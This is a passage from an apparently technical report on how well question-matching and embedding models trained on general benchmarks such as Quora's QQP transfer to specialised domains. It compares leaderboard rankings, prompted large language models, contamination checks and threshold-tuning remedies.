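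MRPC is a better candidate for a real difference in the rule. Its creators used a classifier to gather likely paraphrases from the news, so its pairs have many words in common. A model that relied on shared words would call most of them paraphrases and be right about two-thirds of the time. Pushp and colleagues' model was 51% accurate, so it must have rejected at least a quarter of the true paraphrases. Zhang, Bai and colleagues' LSTM was 52% accurate. Rejecting true paraphrases is the opposite of the error on PAWS, where models accepted too many pairs.

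MRPC's annotators may have been more lenient than Quora's. In 100 MRPC paraphrases, Lan and colleagues counted an average of 0.60 places per pair where one sentence gave more information than the other. In a question, an extra detail often changes the answer. But they found even more such additions in their Twitter paraphrases, 0.79 per pair, and training BERT on Quora helped somewhat there. MRPC also contains statements rather than questions, so the difference may come from the text and not the annotators' standards.

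Models also learn the peculiarities of datasets other than QQP. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a range of pretrained models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on other datasets for the same tasks. Models trained on QQP, for example, were tested on MRPC and Twitter pairs. Across all the tasks, scores fell by an average of 20% of their original value, and the best model's score fell from 89.2 to 74.6. People who had seen only instructions and a few examples from the original dataset also fell well short of 100 on the new ones, scoring 81.3. This suggests that some of the new labels are hard to predict without learning the dataset's conventions.

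The AskUbuntu test is itself artificial in that it includes 100 random non-duplicates for each duplicate. A company's matching system usually first searches for stored questions that resemble the customer's, then uses a classifier to choose among them. These candidates are more like Quora's related questions than like random pairs from a forum. Training on Quora might therefore be more useful in such a system than a score of 0.515 suggests, provided that the company distinguishes "related" from "same" in roughly the way Quora does.

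## Does a higher leaderboard rank predict better results in a specialised domain?

A model that has learned Quora's peculiarities may still be the best choice for a bank if its competitors' scores fall at least as much on the bank's questions. Suppose three models score 90, 88 and 80 on Quora's questions and 70, 68 and 60 on the bank's. Every score is 20 points lower than the leaderboard suggests, but the model ranked first is still the best of the three for the bank.

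Models usually score lower on new kinds of text, sometimes much lower. Their ranking tends to hold when they differ widely in quality, but it is much less reliable for choosing among the top models. In finance, the main comparison of general and specialised rankings covers too few models to settle the question.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. If n models have no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the coefficient is

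ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a leaderboard come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a bank's data. Four models have moved by one place, so the sum of the squared rank differences, Σd², is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

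The rank correlation coefficient doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between models. A swap between two models lowers it by the same amount whether their scores differ by 0.1 points or 20. So when models are nearly tied, a buyer who chooses by leaderboard rank may lose very little performance even if the correlation is low.

### New test sets for SQuAD

The best evidence on language models comes from reading comprehension. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) introduced four new test sets for SQuAD, a general question-answering dataset. The passages came from unused Wikipedia articles, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowd workers wrote and answered questions about them under almost the same instructions as for the original dataset.

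The researchers ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets without retraining them. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500. The last two columns of the table describe the straight line that best predicts a model's new F1 from its old one. R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line explains.

| Source of passages | Models' average loss (F1 points) | People's loss | Slope of line | R² |
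|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, new articles | about 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The models lost far more points on Reddit and Amazon than people did. People lost 3.0 points on Amazon, almost the same as on new Wikipedia articles, so the change of source hardly affected them.

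Yet models' SQuAD scores predicted their scores on the new data well. On average, a model that scored 10 points higher than another on SQuAD scored about 13.6 points higher on Amazon reviews, so the stronger models lost fewer points on the reviews.

The new Wikipedia questions also tested for overfitting to the leaderboard. Developers had been checking their models against the same hidden SQuAD questions for almost four years, and might have selected models that happened to suit those questions. Miller and colleagues found no sign of this, because the newest and highest-scoring models did not lose the most on the new questions.

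A strong overall relation can still hide changes at the top, as these results for some of the models show.

| Model | SQuAD F1 | SQuAD rank | Amazon F1 | Amazon rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 1 | 81.7 | 5 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 2 | 85.7 | 2 |
| BERT-large, tuned version | 93.3 | 6 | 82.5 | 4 |
| BERT-large, baseline | 92.7 | 8 | 80.8 | 8 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 45 | 69.2 | 43 |
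| BiDAF | 77.2 | 93 | 56.2 | 95 |

The leaderboard was a reliable guide for choosing between BERT and BiDAF, an older network, but not between XLNet and XLNet-123. XLNet led XLNet-123 by 0.2 points on the leaderboard but trailed it by four on other data. XLNet did even worse on New York Times articles, where its F1 score fell by nearly 10 points and its exact-match rate by 40, a problem that had not appeared in its Wikipedia results. Unusual punctuation characters were a suspected cause, but replacing them did not remove the drop.

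These tests are also more likely to preserve leaderboard rankings than a move to a bank's data. Miller and colleagues changed the passages but kept the task and the instructions to annotators the same. A bank's question pairs may also differ from Quora's in how they were selected and in what counts as a match.

### Other tests of the relation

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 models on seven datasets, split or paired to create a change of topic or style between training and testing. On one test of sentence similarity, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35% on the new type of text, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. BERT, trained on transcribed telephone calls to judge whether one sentence followed from another, was 81.4% accurate on such calls and 82.3% accurate on letters.

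Models with similar benchmark scores sometimes performed differently on other data. On IMDb film reviews, their accuracy was similar when they were trained and tested on the same kind of review, but differed much more when the training and test reviews came from different sources. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about pretraining. Of the ten models it compared, the pretrained ones were less robust than older designs when part of the data was noisy.

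Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same relation in computer vision, using more than 3,000 trained models. On new versions of several standard image collections, a straight line explained at least 99% of the variation in accuracy, after a rescaling that spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The relation was much weaker when models had to check slides of breast tissue for tumours. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

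Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that many earlier tests of language models on new data were too easy because the new data was so similar to the training data. They trained T5-large to classify the opinions in Amazon reviews. It was 90.9% accurate on Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, but only 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a collection of sentences that people selected or wrote to be difficult for models.

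The BOSS benchmark has 20 datasets for five tasks, and the selection favoured new datasets on which a model did badly. For most pairs of original and new datasets, models that did better on the original also did better on the new one. The exception was the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. As models improved on MNLI, a general dataset for this task, their accuracy on ANLI, which people had written to fool models, first fell and then rose.

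Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation between accuracy on benchmark data and accuracy on data from a different distribution can even become negative when the training data contain labelling errors and the inputs have many features that are irrelevant to the task or work only as shortcuts. QQP has noisy labels and well-known shortcuts, so this could also happen in question matching.

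The *GLUE-X* tests, which include models trained on QQP, suggest that such reversals are not typical. Yang and colleagues found a linear relation between scores on the original and new datasets in most cases. They also ranked 21 models on each of eight tasks and averaged each model's ranks, so the best possible average was 1. The leader, ELECTRA-large, averaged 2.25 on GLUE and 2.13 on the new datasets. DistilBERT, GPT-2 and the smaller version of BERT scored lowest on the new datasets. Some models changed places, such as RoBERTa-large, which was 0.1 points ahead of T5-large on GLUE but 1.2 points behind it on the new datasets.

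### Embedding models in finance

For embedding models, the best-known evidence that leaderboard rankings do not carry over to specialised domains comes from finance. Tang and Yang (2025) ranked models on MTEB and on their financial benchmark, *FinMTEB*, and calculated Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings for each type of task. Each coefficient's p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong, positive or negative, if the two rankings were unrelated.

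| Task | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Retrieval | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Reranking | −0.10 | 0.87 |
| Classifying pairs | −0.30 | 0.62 |
| Clustering | −0.70 | 0.18 |
| Classifying texts | −0.80 | 0.10 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant, and Tang and Yang conclude that a model that does well on MTEB need not do well on financial tasks. But the test had little chance of finding a significant correlation with so few models. They describe comparing seven, but the published figures fit only five. If there are no ties, five models can only produce coefficients that are multiples of 0.1, as all of these are, and seven models cannot produce a coefficient of 0.30. The p-values also match a sample of five.

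With so few models, a coefficient must reach 0.9 to be significant under the test used, which means the two orders must be identical or differ by a single swap of neighbours. The earlier example, in which two neighbouring pairs swap places, has a coefficient of 0.8 and would not be significant. For the measured coefficient of 0.30, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with almost any relation between the two orders.

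Still, these results would be surprising if ranks carried over well on every task. Four of the seven coefficients are negative, and strong underlying agreement would rarely produce values of −0.7 and −0.8, even with only five models. The models' order may really differ on some tasks, or the five may have been so close in quality that small differences between datasets changed their order.

Tang and Yang's main results cover 15 systems. NV-Embed-v2, the former MTEB leader, comes sixth with an average of 63.2 out of 100. An embedding model that they trained on financial text comes first with 67.7, narrowly ahead of a general commercial model, voyage-3-large.

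The average can also be misleading for a particular task. Bag-of-words, which only counts words, comes 13th overall but first at rating the similarity of financial sentences, where it scores 48.5 against 43.8 for the best neural model. Tang and Yang attribute this partly to standard legal wording, which recurs throughout company reports and leads embedding models to rate different passages as similar. The task has only two English datasets, both from annual reports, so word counting may not do as well on customers' questions.

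In medicine, the differences between leading models may be too small to rank them reliably. The accuracy of Gill and colleagues' ten general models on the doctors' question pairs varied by only seven points. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so chance could easily change the order of neighbouring models.

### Library catalogues and the number of models

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) makes a larger comparison, in library cataloguing. It introduces a benchmark of 62,899 documents written by language models, with labels from the Library of Congress, such as subject and genre. When Bommarito searched MTEB's software in August 2026, none of the 1,451 tasks it defined involved library cataloguing.

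To see whether results on machine-written documents apply to real ones, Bommarito also used catalogue records from university libraries and passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of older books. The scores did not transfer to the real documents. A simple word-based classifier trained on SHELF had a macro F1 of 88 on SHELF's own documents but 32 on the Gutenberg passages. Training it on Gutenberg passages instead raised its score on them to 51. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the fall from 88 to 32 is a source drop of 56 points, of which 19 come from unsuitable training and 37 from harder data.

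The order of the models carried over much better. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models by how well a classifier could identify a document's subject from their embeddings. The SHELF ranking correlated at 0.87 with the Gutenberg ranking and at 0.77 with the ranking on the catalogue records. The 95% intervals are wide (0.61 to 0.98 and 0.43 to 0.96) but exclude zero. For judging whether two documents have the same subject, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.94.

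SHELF's results also suggest that correlations from small comparisons, like the one in finance, can be unreliable. The correlation between models' ranks for identifying subjects and for identifying 133 types of document was 0.45 when only nine models had finished, but 0.82 with all 24. The first nine were mostly cheap, small models, so the group's small size and narrow range may both have lowered the coefficient.

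The full group has the opposite problem, because it includes models that were never trained to produce sentence embeddings. These models predictably perform poorly, which makes the rankings agree more. When Bommarito removed the three weakest models, the lowest correlation with real documents fell from 0.77 to 0.66. None of the models had more than 596 million parameters, so the study does not cover the largest models on current leaderboards.

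SHELF and FinMTEB also address different questions. In SHELF, Bommarito compared three library collections with the same subject classes and did not test whether MTEB's ranking predicts results on any of them. By analogy, a test built for a bank's own task may rank models usefully even if its scores are unrealistic.

### Larger models

Model size is an even less reliable guide than rank. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT lost as much accuracy on new text as smaller ones. RoBERTa lost less than the large version of BERT, a difference they attribute mainly to its larger and more varied pretraining text. They found that compressing a model, as in DistilBERT, could make it less robust.

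Yang and colleagues concluded that a model's design affected its results on new datasets more than its number of parameters did. ELECTRA-large, with 334 million parameters, beat T5-large, which has 738 million. In finance, NV-Embed-v2 scored only 0.2 points higher than bge-large-en-v1.5, which is about a twentieth of its size. TF-IDF, a method that gives more weight to rare words and uses no neural network, came third of 25 on SHELF's subject task.

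Model size may still help. The four best models in *GLUE-X* all have more than 300 million parameters, and most of the leading models in *FinMTEB* are large. But these models differ in design and training data, so their results do not isolate the effect of size.

### Private test sets

A public benchmark can also lose its value because developers train on it. A hidden test set can expose this, as it did with SQuAD, whose development questions and answers are public but whose test set is not. Most models scored about the same on both sets, but three scored higher on the development set because their developers had trained them directly on it.

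Embedding benchmarks have a similar problem because some developers train their models on the training portions of MTEB's datasets. RTEB, a newer benchmark within the MTEB project, covers retrieval in fields such as law, finance, healthcare and programming. It combines public datasets with private ones that developers cannot see. A model that does much better on the public datasets than on the private ones may have been trained on examples similar to the public ones.

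RTEB results do not always include the private datasets. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) reports scores for the 16 open datasets only, so those scores lack the protection that the private ones provide. SHELF's software can instead generate new documents after a model's training has finished, but models may treat machine-written text differently from text written by people.

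Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on its answers, but it does not make the test relevant to a bank. In a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, cited by Bommarito, Bean and colleagues found recurring weaknesses in construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, all three of FinMTEB's English pair-classification tests use news headlines, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can match customers' questions.

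### Predicting results from a few labelled examples

A company can avoid some of these problems by labelling a small sample of its own data. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tested how well ten labelled examples identify the better of two models. One of their experiments used models trained on QQP and tested on PAWS, the set of question pairs with swapped words.

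The researchers first made several versions of RoBERTa by adding different small amounts of PAWS data to the training. The versions performed similarly on QQP but differently on PAWS, so QQP scores were little help in choosing between them. They then repeatedly drew ten PAWS pairs and picked the model with the higher accuracy on them, which was the better model 88.7% of the time.

Choosing the more confident model was right only 9.2% of the time, far worse than tossing a coin. Models that rely on shared words are probably very confident about PAWS pairs, where that shortcut fails. A company with no labelled data therefore should not choose a model by its confidence.

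Ten examples were a much less reliable way to compare models with different designs. Across PAWS and a similar test of sentence inference, a sample of ten identified the better model only 61.0% of the time. On PAWS, for example, ELECTRA was 80.5% accurate and DeBERTa 71.8%, but a sample of ten favoured ELECTRA in only 64.4% of draws.

Singhal and colleagues also measured how strongly the swapped words influenced each model's decisions. This measure picked the better model 91.4% of the time for the related versions of RoBERTa, slightly more often than accuracy did, but only 17% of the time for ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Using it also requires knowing in advance which shortcut to look for, and a company with a new collection of questions seldom knows that.

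A simpler way to identify the better model is to label more pairs. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of a bank's pairs. Only the better model is right on 12.5% of all pairs, and only the other is right on 7.5%, so their accuracy differs by five points. If ties are settled by a coin toss, a random sample of 10 pairs identifies the better model about 63% of the time, a sample of 50 about 79%, and a sample of 200 about 94%.

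Predicting a model's actual score also takes more than ten question pairs. For a model that is 80% accurate, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 10 pairs and 5.5 with 200.

A shortened test can preserve the ranking of models well if it comes from the right data. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compared a shortened collection of English retrieval tests with the original. Across 19 models, the rank correlation was 0.973, and no model moved by more than three places.

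A bank would still have to choose its sample carefully. If only 1% of its candidate pairs are duplicates, a random sample of 200 would contain about two, which is too few to measure recall. The bank could instead pair real customers' queries with the stored questions its search system returns, and label those pairs, since they are the ones the model will have to classify.

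## Do large language models have the same weakness?

Large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini can compare two questions without fine-tuning. They were trained on far more specialised text than BERT, but that text does not show where a particular organisation draws the line between "same" and "related". In a 2026 comparison on customer-support questions from the phone company Sprint, ten such models were 79% to 87% accurate, while 24 of the 26 embedding models were at least 98% accurate. The results below for Quora's pairs and PAWS come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better.

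### How prompting differs from fine-tuning

A generative language model continues a text one token at a time. A developer can use it to match questions without changing its parameters, by writing a prompt that contains both questions and an instruction to answer yes or no. A program then reads the reply. A few-shot prompt also includes some labelled pairs as examples, and a zero-shot prompt does not.

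Large language models have much more pretraining than BERT. Meta trained LLaMA-33B, a 2023 model with 33 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, hundreds of times as much text as BERT's 3.3 billion words. That much text includes a good deal of public medical, legal and financial writing, so these models are less likely to fail because a term is unfamiliar.

A prompt can also include a rule for what counts as a duplicate. A hospital could write that two questions about a drug differ if they concern different stages of pregnancy, whereas BERT would have to learn this rule from labelled pairs.

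Many prompts, however, leave the rule vague. *Anchor Points* (2023) lists three prompts for QQP, taken from a public collection. The model must decide whether an answer to the first question would also answer the second in one prompt, whether the questions are duplicates in another, and whether they ask the same thing in the third. These rules can give different labels to the same pair. An answer to "What are your opening hours this week?" also answers "Are you open on Sunday?", but the two questions do not ask the same thing, and an answer to the Sunday question would not answer the other.

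### Prompted models on Quora's pairs

In *Enhancing semantical text understanding with fine-tuned large language models*, Han, Shi and Tsui (2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned models on QQP's public data. They used LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained further on 52,000 examples of following instructions. The balanced accuracies in the table are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

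| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not duplicate" | 63% | 50% |
| LLaMA-33B, five examples in the prompt | 63% | 60% |
| Alpaca-65B, no examples | 71% | 71% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on 100,000 Quora pairs | 89% | 88% |

The fine-tuned model performs far better than Alpaca-65B, which has nine times as many parameters. Han and colleagues did not compare different wordings of the prompt, so the prompted models may have been capable of more. With no examples, both LLaMA models were less than 1% accurate. Reversing all their answers would have made them more than 99% accurate if they had been answering yes or no, so they had probably written replies that the program could not read as either.

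GPT-4 did better in Theron's test, with the equivalent of 82% balanced accuracy, but it still fell short of a small fine-tuned encoder.

Fine-tuning a much larger model adds little. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs and submitted its answers to GLUE. It scored 90.3% accuracy and 74.4 F1, almost the same as XLNet's 90.4% and 74.7. Pushp and colleagues describe their own model, which is about 900 times smaller than Llama, as competitive with it. However, they compare their model's score on Quora's public pairs with Llama's score on GLUE's hidden set.

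Llama 3.1 was trained on fewer labelled pairs than XLNet, so more training might raise its score. But it had much more pretraining, so it probably understands everyday questions better than XLNet does. Its score is more likely limited by inconsistencies in Quora's labels, which a model can't predict from general knowledge.

### Changing the rule by changing the prompt

Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, tested how much the wording of the rule matters. They asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". For comparison, they fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on word-swapped pairs from the Wikipedia part of PAWS.

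They tested both models on ten datasets. PAWS-X is a multilingual version of PAWS. Five other datasets contain only pairs that are similar to some degree but are not paraphrases, and two contain only paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got wrong.

| | Llama 3, "paraphrases" | Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" | Llama 3, "expressing the same content" | XLM-R, trained on PAWS |
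|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (swapped words) | 44.7 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 15.2 |
| MRPC (news) | 23.6 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 33.4 |
| Five sets with no paraphrases | 9.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 30.0 |
| Two sets with only paraphrases | 11.8 | 41.0 | 36.4 | 18.3 |

XLM-R shows the weakness seen earlier in models trained on Quora. It does well on the kind of pair it was trained on, but wrongly labels as paraphrases 30% of the pairs in the five sets that contain none. On MRPC, it does no better than a program that labels every pair a paraphrase.

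Llama 3 rejects those ordinary non-paraphrases much more reliably, but it does badly on pairs with swapped words. When asked whether PAWS-X pairs are "paraphrases", it makes about as many errors as always answering "no", which would be wrong on 44% of them. When Michail and colleagues used the same wording to have it label PAWS's English training pairs, it accepted 79% as paraphrases, although only 44% are. This looks like a milder form of the shortcut that BERT learned from Quora.

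The change of wording seems to have moved Llama 3's cut-off without making it better at telling the pairs apart. When asked about "semantic equivalence", it accepted 59% of the training pairs. If it behaved similarly on PAWS-X, the error rates imply these results:

| Wording | Paraphrases accepted | Other pairs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paraphrases" | about 89% | about 29% | about 59% |
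| "Semantically equivalent" | about 71% | about 50% | about 60% |

Examples had a similar effect. Adding four labelled pairs from PAWS to the "paraphrases" prompt lowered the error on PAWS-X from 44.7% to 39.0%, but raised it from 11.8% to 31.6% on the sets with only paraphrases. Llama 3 became stricter everywhere, so it also rejected more true paraphrases. With all three wordings, it rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl".

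These results come from one small model, which Michail and colleagues compressed to four bits per parameter, so a stronger model may follow a stated rule more closely. Their prompts also varied by only a word or two and did not specify which differences matter.

Longer instructions do not always help either. *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023) covers a related task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The table shows the F1 scores of three OpenAI models.

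| | No examples | Ten examples | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-mini | 81.2 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4 | 89.6 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 91.7 | 86.5 |

Ten examples helped only GPT-4o, and written rules lowered all three scores. A company that writes its rule into a prompt therefore still needs labelled pairs to test whether the prompt works.

### Language models against embedding models

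*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compares ten language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks, including Sprint's questions. The language models included three from Google's Gemini 3 family and open models such as Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but not GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 77.6 across the five categories of task, and the best embedding model, Octen-8B, averaged 77.2, a difference well within what chance could produce.

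Four of the tasks require a yes-or-no judgement about a pair of texts. El Assadi and colleagues call the measure average precision in one place and average precision or accuracy in another. The scores on the three tasks with 500 pairs are all multiples of 0.2, as accuracies on 500 pairs must be, so the table treats them as accuracies.

| | Range of ten language models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best embedding model |
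|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint (customer support) | 78.8–86.6 | 82.2 | 99.8 |
| Twitter (paraphrases) | 75.4–87.6 | 82.8 | 90.2 |
| LegalBench (legal texts) | 67.2–77.4 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| RTE3 (whether one text implies another) | 88.8–96.7 | 95.4 | 85.7 |

The embedding models had an advantage because El Assadi and colleagues chose each one's similarity threshold to give the best result on the test pairs. The language models saw no labels. Yet this advantage cannot explain much of the gap on Sprint. An accuracy of 99.8% means one error in 500 pairs, so almost every duplicate must have scored higher for similarity than almost every non-duplicate. A threshold chosen on other Sprint pairs would probably have worked nearly as well.

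Sprint's pairs are easy to rank because the non-duplicates are random questions with few words in common, as BM25's near-perfect score showed. A language model would seldom label such questions as duplicates, so most of its errors were probably real duplicates that it labelled as different because of some detail. El Assadi and colleagues did not publish false positives and false negatives separately. If this explanation is right, the language models interpreted the questions correctly but applied a stricter rule than Sprint's annotators.

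These scores are not comparable with the 97.9% that Pushp and colleagues' model achieved on Sprint, because 99% of the Sprint pairs were non-duplicates. In the new test, the more common label can account for no more than about 73% of the pairs. The weakest embedding model scored 73.4% at its best threshold, and that score must be at least as high as the score from giving every pair the more common label.

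On legal pairs, neither embedding models nor language models have a clear lead, since each score has a margin of error of about four points. Language models are better at judging whether one text implies another. Seventeen of the 26 embedding models scored exactly 84.8 on that task, which is probably the score for always giving the more common answer. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a relation that holds in only one, whereas a user can specify that relation in a language model's prompt.

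The retrieval tasks are closer to what a company with prepared answers needs, because the model has to find the right text in a collection. The table shows how often the first result was correct or, for statutes, the share of relevant texts returned as the first result.

| | Texts in collection | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 154 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| Public health | 172 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
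| Finance | 415 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| Indian legal statutes | 82 | 14.5 | 23.2 |

Each task has at most 100 queries, so only the lead on consumer contracts is clearly too large to be chance. Gemini also had the whole collection in its prompt, which is impractical for a large collection. One run of the benchmark cost $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11 cents with Octen-8B.

A method that takes less computation uses embeddings to find likely matches and a language model to reorder them. On a set of searches that require reasoning, this raised a strong embedding model's score from 22.3 to 35.1, but on ordinary searches by meaning it lowered the score from 63.1 to 58.9. Matching a customer's query to a stored question is usually more like the ordinary searches, so reordering may not be worth the extra computation.

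### General and specialised models

A prompted general model can beat a specialised one when the task depends on knowledge. In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (2023), GPT-4 was 72% accurate on one question-answering dataset without any examples, almost 30 points ahead of the best fine-tuned model. But across all 12 biomedical datasets in the paper, the best fine-tuned models, many of them biomedical versions of BERT, averaged 0.65. The best large language model averaged 0.46 without examples and 0.49 with five.

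These are old models, but *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The task was to find and classify medical terms in Japanese clinical text. Two fine-tuned BERT models had an F1 of about 0.84. Nine prompted language models scored much lower. The best, MedGemma-27B, reached only 0.34, even though it is a medical model. After fine-tuning, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models.

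The larger models evidently could do the task but probably lacked the dataset's scheme for which terms to mark and how to classify them. Output length limits also differed between the prompted and fine-tuned tests, so some of the gain may have another cause. Marking terms depends more on exact conventions than a yes-or-no judgement does.

A fine-tuned model may lose its lead on a different dataset. *Question* (Fischer, Fürst and colleagues, 2024) compared small fine-tuned models with prompted language models at answering questions about a text. The fine-tuned models won on SQuAD2, the dataset they were trained on, but recent language models won on three of five other question-answering datasets. A prompted model has no single training dataset whose conventions it might carry over, so it may be the better choice for a company with no labelled pairs.

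Further pretraining on specialised text seems to add less than fine-tuning on the task. In Balde and colleagues' experiments, it raised Llama-3.1's score for summarising medical cases by only about two points. None of these studies compares a general language model with one tuned for finance or law, and none tests either kind on the doctors' medical pairs or PARADE's definitions.

### What more training text cannot supply

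A larger model may have learned that "poa" usually means power of attorney, because the abbreviation is common in public documents. It cannot have learned a product name that a bank uses only internally, or a different meaning that the bank's staff give to "poa". The developer can add a glossary to the prompt, much as Fidelity's engineers expanded abbreviations before matching.

An organisation's own categories are harder to guess, as El Assadi and colleagues found with Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions in 77 categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro put "How do I locate my card?" in the category for lost or stolen cards. That is a sensible reading, but the official label is "card arrival", because the dataset treats such questions as delivery questions. Embedding models avoided this mistake by comparing the question with labelled examples such as "Where is my card?"

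The best embedding model classified 91.6% of Banking77's questions correctly, compared with 85.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The embedding models used the full set of labelled training questions, while Gemini had only the category names and a description of the task. The difference therefore reflects the labels as well as the type of model.

A few examples in the prompt do not replace the full set. When El Assadi and colleagues added five, the accuracy of a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 83.1% to 16.5%. Five examples cover at most five of the 77 categories, and the model may have chosen mainly among those. They think more examples are unlikely to help, but this experiment did not test a prompt that covered every category. More reasoning did not help either, since reducing it changed the model's accuracy by less than a point on the three classification tasks they tried.

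New facts, such as a change to the 401k contribution limit, can also change which questions match. A model whose training ended in 2025 cannot reliably determine whether the limit changed in 2026. The prompt can supply the date and the new limit, but someone at the company has to keep both up to date.

### Leaked test questions

Public scores can also be too high because a model's training data included the test questions and their answers. This effect has been measured with GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems built to match the older GSM8K. According to Bommarito, some models were up to eight points less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

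A simple calculation shows how much memorisation such a gap could involve. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the test questions and answers the rest with accuracy a. Its public score is then

public score = m + (1 − m)a

If a model's real accuracy is 80% but it scores 88% on a public test, it has memorised 40% of the questions. A model that remembers questions only partly would need to have seen more than 40% of them to reach the same score.

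Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. Bommarito cites work showing that this check misses reworded versions of the test questions. This is a particular problem for question matching, where the test consists largely of reworded questions.

The labels for QQP's public pairs and for PAWS were online before Meta trained the LLaMA models discussed here. Those models still did poorly on both datasets when prompted, so if the labels were in their training data, they helped little. Such exposure could matter more for newer models and for embedding models. Sprint's pairs have been public since 2018, and some of the embedding models' near-perfect scores might come from training on data that included them.

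Michail and colleagues reduced this risk by building most of their benchmark from datasets made for other tasks. A model that had memorised whether one sentence implied another would not have memorised whether the two were paraphrases. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) instead keeps producing new tests. On one version, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 66% in quantitative finance, 58% in computer science and 41% in physics, each with a standard error of about seven points. Finance was therefore no harder for this model than computer science, although none of the questions concerned a particular company's products or rules.

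## Which remedies work, and what do they show about the cause?

A remedy that works can help explain why the model failed. If a bank continues a model's pretraining on unlabelled customer queries and the model's score rises by ten points, unfamiliar text must have been part of the problem, because the queries had no labels showing which questions count as the same. Few remedies are that easy to interpret. Fine-tuning on the bank's own labelled pairs often brings the largest gain, but it supplies the bank's vocabulary, its mix of pairs and its rule for "same question" all at once, so the gain alone doesn't show which of these the model lacked.

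Resetting the threshold and adding keyword matching take little effort and are worth trying first. On one technical forum, further pretraining recovers most of the performance lost by training on an unrelated forum's labels, but little of what is lost by training on Quora's. This difference is some of the best evidence that unfamiliar text is only part of the problem.

### Resetting the threshold

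Choosing a threshold requires some labelled pairs but no training:

1. Calculate the model's similarity score for every labelled pair.
2. Sort the scores and try a threshold between each two neighbours.
3. At each threshold, calculate the measure that matters, such as balanced accuracy, or recall at a required level of precision.
4. Keep the best threshold and test it on other labelled pairs.

Suppose five duplicate pairs have similarity scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.78, and five non-duplicates have scores of 0.90, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.71. At a threshold of 0.70, the system classifies all ten pairs as duplicates and gets five right. At 0.83, it gets eight right. No threshold does better, because the non-duplicate at 0.90 scores higher than three of the duplicates, and moving the threshold does not change that order.

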